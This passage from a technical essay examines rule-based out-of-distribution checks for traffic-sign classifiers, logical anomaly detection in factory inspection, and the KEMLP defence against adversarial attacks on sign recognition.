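The explanations are also limited because they describe the networks' outputs, which may have little to do with the image. Kirchheim and Ortmeier give the example of a supposed stop sign that isn't an octagon. Taken literally, the broken rule describes a stop sign with the wrong shape. The simpler explanation is that the image doesn't show a stop sign, but a rule about shapes cannot provide that explanation.

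A broken rule can also mean that the classifier misread an ordinary sign, and in use this may be the more common cause. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is an outlier, that the rules catch 72% of outliers, and that they reject 0.2% of ordinary signs, which is close to the upper limit estimated earlier. In a million images, the check then rejects 720 outliers and about 2,000 ordinary signs. Ordinary signs account for nearly three quarters of the rejections, even though the check is 360 times as likely to reject an outlier as an ordinary sign.

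LogicOOD flags some inputs for low confidence even though they break no rule. When it catches 95% of the traffic-sign outliers, about 23 of those 95 percentage points come from such cases. For roughly a quarter of the outliers it detects, the system can therefore explain the alarm only with a number, as an ordinary detector does.

Kirchheim and colleagues argue that they can explain even the failure on outlier 3, because the networks took it for a blue, circular sign. This explanation is useful to an engineer who already knows that the system made a mistake, but it would not have alerted anyone beforehand, since a real keep-left sign gets the same one. Neither paper tests whether people make better decisions when they see a broken rule than when they see only a score.

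### Unrelated images

Nearly all the published results for the check come from tests on unrelated images. Kirchheim and Ortmeier describe their eight test collections as covering "near and far OOD data", but none consists of unfamiliar traffic signs.

If the networks give the same three answers for nearly every image in a noise collection, the rules catch almost all of the collection when that combination is invalid and almost none of it when the combination is valid. Two such collections among eight could move the average share of outliers caught by up to 25 percentage points, even if the system handled real photographs exactly as before. The rules could therefore average 72% by catching about 72% of most kinds of image, or by catching all of some kinds and far less of others.

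These tests also differ from what a car is likely to encounter. A driving system normally searches the camera image for regions that look like signs and passes only those to the classifier, so the classifier would rarely receive an image of a sofa. It is more likely to receive advertising boards, damaged signs and foreign signs, which tend to have the colours and shapes that the rules permit.

### Forbidden combinations

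Kirchheim and Ortmeier introduce their method using the example of blue stop signs. The logic fits this case best, because a blue stop sign does break a rule and the networks only have to predict its attributes correctly for the check to catch it. But neither the 2024 nor the 2025 tests include any blue stop signs.

If all three networks classify a blue stop sign correctly, the state is ⟨stop sign, blue, octagon⟩, which is invalid. If the unusual colour leads the class network to choose "keep right", the state becomes ⟨keep right, blue, octagon⟩, which is also invalid because keep-right signs are circles. The sign passes the check if the colour network reports red, or if the class and shape networks both change their answers to match a blue, circular sign. The first failure requires only one error, and a colour network that has learned to recognise stop signs by their lettering would make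 it every time.

This test would be easy to run. A program could replace red with blue in the dataset's stop sign photographs and count how many get an invalid state. The test should also include ordinary detectors, because the altered signs' features might be unusual enough for the Mahalanobis method to catch them without rules.

### Evidence from factory inspection

The closest published evidence comes from factories, where a product can be faulty even when all its parts are normal. *UniSLAD* (2026) describes the usual test collection, MVTec LOCO, which has 3,644 images of breakfast boxes, juice bottles, screw bags, pushpins and splicing connectors. Some of the faulty products have structural anomalies, such as scratches, dents or contamination. Others have logical anomalies, such as a missing or misplaced object, which break a constraint on the product as a whole. According to *Component-aware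 anomaly detection framework for adjustable and logical industrial visual inspection* (2023), the test set contains 575 normal images, 432 with structural anomalies and 561 with logical ones.

Suppose every correct bag contains two screws, two nuts and two washers. A bag with three screws and one nut breaks this rule, but every small region of the photograph looks normal, so a detector that looks for unusual regions misses it. *Set Features for Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports that the baseline methods it tested scored close to chance (50% AUROC) on the screw bags.

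On the traffic-sign outliers, by contrast, confidence alone worked so well that the rules could improve detection only slightly. If written rules can make a large difference, it should be on inputs like the screw bags, where the parts are familiar and only their combination is wrong.

Dahmardeh and colleagues built NeSyLAD for this problem. One network divides the image into components. The system extracts readable rules from network activations and uses them to detect and explain anomalies. They evaluated it on all five types of product and describe its detection accuracy as high, though the abstract gives no figure. Because these rules come from what a network has learned, they differ from traffic regulations, which exist independently of any training data.

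Other systems divide the work differently. *SGDB* (2026) trains a network to recognise components, partly on edited images with corrected component labels, and a fixed program then checks the constraints. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes two systems that use language models to help with the rules. In LogiCode, experts extract rules from normal images, and a language model writes the code that checks them. LogSAD's developers wrote matching rules based on proposals from GPT-4V, which was given a few normal images and descriptions of the benchmark's constraints. Both LogiCode and LogSAD apply rules to what an image contains, so they are closer to the traffic-sign check than to the inventory monitor described earlier.

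*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection* proposes a method that uses a language model only to help generate artificial anomalies for training. A classifier learns from these anomalies and computes the outlier score by itself. This classifier may tolerate small recognition errors better than a fixed program, but a person who sees an alarm can no longer look up which rule caused it.

Logical anomalies can also be detected without written rules. *CSAD* (2024), which uses none, reached an AUROC of 95.3% on MVTec LOCO. It learns to divide images into components without manual labels, and combines histograms of the components with a second module that compares the outputs of trained networks. Although the 95.3% covers the whole dataset rather than logical anomalies alone, it makes CSAD a strong baseline for testing whether explicit rules improve detection.

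I would be careful about applying these results to blue stop signs. The factory camera photographs a known product in a controlled setting, so the component network works on objects much like those in its training images. In several of these systems, a program also measures or counts the components after the network finds them, so the count depends directly on the picture. The traffic-sign colour network, in contrast, may output the colour that the sign should have.

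### New classes that obey every rule

A new type of sign can be easy or impossible for the check to detect, depending on its colour and shape. Suppose the colour and shape networks describe it correctly as the pair $a^*$. The class network has to choose a known class $\hat{y}$, whose official pair is $a(\hat{y})$. The check accepts the sign whenever the two match, so

$$P(\text{accepted}) = P\big(a(\hat{y}) = a^*\big)$$

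If no known sign has the new sign's colour and shape, the check rejects the new sign whatever label the class network gives it. If some known signs do have them, the check misses the new sign whenever the class network labels it as one of those signs. If that happens for 90% of the images, the check catches only 10%.

The more reliably the class network labels an unfamiliar sign as the most similar known one, the more outliers the check misses, because the label more often fits the sign's colour and shape. More accurate colour and shape networks do not help, because the formula already assumes that they are perfect.

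Whether the check catches a foreign sign depends on the label the network gives it. Japan's stop signs, for example, are triangles that point downwards. If a network trained on German signs labels one "stop sign", its shape breaks the rule for stop signs and the check catches it. But the network may label it "yield", because German yield signs are also triangles that point downwards. If the rules list yield signs as red triangles, the check accepts this label, and the car would give way where it should stop. The 2024 and 2025 papers do not test foreign signs, which would provide unfamiliar classes with realistic colours, shapes and weather.

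In *Visual Concept Networks*, Ganguly, Gupta and Chaudhary (2024) compared near and far outliers with a detector that also relies on things a person can name but has no rules. An object-detection network finds the objects in a photograph, and a program turns them into a graph with one node per type of object and edges between the types present. An embedding method then compresses the graph into a list of numbers for a classifier. The far task was to distinguish outdoor pictures of churches from pictures of dining rooms, and the near task was to distinguish living rooms from dining rooms. Each category had 100,000 images, a fifth of them for testing.

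With most embedding methods, the AUROC on test images was between 86% and 91% for the far task, but only between 53% and 56% for the near one. The best combination of embedding and classifier reached 91.5% on the far task and 70.2% on the near one. The near results were poor even though these classifiers had trained on both kinds of scene, and a detector trained only on the ID class would have less information to use.

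Living rooms and dining rooms contain many of the same objects, so a list of objects leaves out much of what distinguishes them. This probably explains the gap, and it applies to rules too, since a rule such as "a dining room has a table" would accept many living rooms. But the results may exaggerate the problem, because the graphs seem to have preserved little detail. Five of the eight embedding methods had the same AUROC, 90.27%, on the far task, so they may all have used one simple property, such as how many objects the network had found. Better concepts could narrow the gap, just as a detector for the symbol on a sign could separate signs with the same colour and shape.

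### Deliberately altered inputs

Some adversarial attacks make pixel changes that are hard to see, while others make physical changes, such as putting stickers on a stop sign. If either kind of change causes the class network to misclassify the input but not the shape network, their outputs may contradict each other.

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, used this idea to correct a classifier's labels. Their system, KEMLP, combines a main classifier with auxiliary detectors for properties such as the shape and content of a sign. It has two kinds of rule:

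- A permissive rule runs from a property to the class: if the sign has the word "STOP" on it, it is a stop sign.
- A preventative rule runs from the class to a property: if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon.

For a yes/no question such as "Is this a stop sign?", KEMLP computes the probability of each answer $o$ as

$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big(b_o + w_*[o = s_*] + \sum_i w_i[s_i \rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j[o \rightarrow s_j]\Big)$$

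Here $s_*$ is the main classifier's answer, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the answers of the permissive and preventative detectors, and $b_o$ is a constant for each answer. The brackets again equal 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and the weights $w$ work as in a Markov logic network.

Suppose the main classifier has a weight of 2, the two auxiliary detectors have a weight of 3 each, and the constants are zero. These are the results for three altered signs:

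| Altered sign | Main classifier: stop sign? | "STOP" detected? | Octagon detected? | Probability of "stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | yes | no | no | 27% |
| Stop sign | no | yes | yes | 73% |
| Stop sign with unreadable lettering | no | no | yes | 12% |

KEMLP corrects the first two mistakes but not the third. Detecting an octagon satisfies the preventative rule for both possible answers, so it does not make "stop sign" more probable. Only a permissive rule can restore a label the main classifier missed. The traffic-sign OOD check uses only preventative rules, so it can reject a label but cannot find the right one.

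Gürel and colleagues also proved when the auxiliary detectors improve on the main classifier. A detector's truth rate $\alpha$ is how often it supports the right answer in the cases its rule is meant for. For the "STOP" detector, this is the share of stop signs on which it finds the word. The false rate $\epsilon$ is how often it supports the wrong answer, here the share of other signs on which it finds the word. In the simplest case, the main classifier is right on every ordinary image and wrong on every altered one, and there are $n$ permissive and $n$ preventative detectors with identical rates. If both answers are equally common, KEMLP's accuracy, averaged over ordinary and altered images, is at least

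$$1 - e^{-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2}$$

Weak detectors are useful if there are enough of them. With a truth rate of 40% and a false rate of 10%, ten detectors of each kind guarantee an accuracy of 83%. With rates of 80% and 10%, three of each kind guarantee an accuracy of 95%.

Their more general theorem allows the detectors to differ, but its condition can be harder to meet. Suppose half of all images are altered, the main classifier fails on exactly those, and every auxiliary detector has a truth rate of 90% and a false rate of 10%. The condition then holds only with at least seven detectors of each kind. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer detectors may still help.

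Both results assume that, given the right answer, the models' errors are independent within each of two groups, ordinary images and altered images. As in the OOD check, this assumption is the weak point of the theory because a change that misleads one image network often misleads others, and adding detectors that all fail together does not improve the formula's result.

For the experiments, Gürel and colleagues used 12 types of German traffic sign, with 14,880 training images and 3,888 test images. For the physical attacks, they used stop signs. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary classifier in percent, alone and as part of KEMLP. The pixel limits are on a scale of 0 to 255:

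| Test images | Classifier alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.38 | 98.28 |
| Each pixel changed by up to 4 | 67.31 | 85.39 |
| Each pixel changed by up to 8 | 43.13 | 71.76 |
| Each pixel changed by up to 32 | 3.63 | 26.13 |
| Fog designed to mislead the classifier, strong version | 34.18 | 62.83 |
| Ordinary fog | 76.23 | 78.14 |
| Altered contrast | 57.61 | 72.43 |
| Physical attacks on stop signs | 5.0 | 87.5 |

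The gain on physical attacks is the most impressive, but the test was small. Every accuracy in it is a multiple of 2.5%, as expected if there were only 40 images. Against the strongest pixel changes, KEMLP was still wrong almost three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy on unaltered signs also fell by 1.1 points, or about 43 of the 3,888 test images.

KEMLP also helped a classifier already trained on altered images. This adversarial training makes a network more robust but can reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. The most heavily trained version recognised only 74.74% of unaltered signs. KEMLP raised this to 91.46% and raised accuracy against the strongest pixel changes from 29.04% to 41.90%.

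The published figures depend on $\beta$, a setting that expresses a prior belief about the balance between ordinary and altered images. Gürel and colleagues used 0.4 for the physical attacks, 0.8 for the pixel changes and designed fog, and 0.2 for natural disturbances. A defender would have to choose one value without knowing which of these to expect. Gürel and colleagues also tested a single value of 0.5 against 46 attacks and report that KEMLP consistently outperformed the other methods, so the choice of $\beta$ probably does not explain the overall result.

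A more serious limitation is that the deliberate attacks in the results above did not try to fool the auxiliary detectors. Those results came from white-box tests, in which the attacker knew everything about the main classifier. Gürel and colleagues also ran black-box tests, in which the attacker trained a copy of the main classifier or of the whole system and attacked the copy. Attacking a copy of the whole system is closer to attacking all the models, but someone with direct access to every detector could mount a stronger attack.

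Such an attacker can choose a valid state in advance and look for one small change $\delta$ that moves every network towards it:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_i(z_i^{target} \mid x + \delta)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the target value of its concept. To pass off a stop sign as "keep right", the attacker tries to make the networks output "keep right", "blue" and "circle" at once. This is harder than fooling the class network alone, and a small change to the image may not be enough. But if the attack succeeds, the outputs satisfy every rule and may also have high confidence.

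Some attacks have to fool only the class network. An attacker can make a 30 km/h sign pass as a 50 km/h sign this way, because both signs have the same colour and shape. KEMLP can resist this attack if one of its content detectors reads the number.

The KEMLP results are still encouraging for an OOD check, since the auxiliary detectors can correct the main classifier only when they disagree with it. An OOD check would reject the images on which they disagree instead of relabelling them, which requires less from the detectors. But we can't tell from the accuracies how many altered images, or how many ordinary ones, would break a rule.

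Later work, such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, has looked for guarantees that do not depend on a particular attack. Gürel and colleagues note that certified defences against small changes hold only up to a certain size, so a large sticker may fall outside the guarantee. They also suggest building auxiliary detectors with different techniques, such as using traditional computer vision instead of a neural network to find an octagon. An attacker would then need a change that misleads two quite different programs in matching ways.
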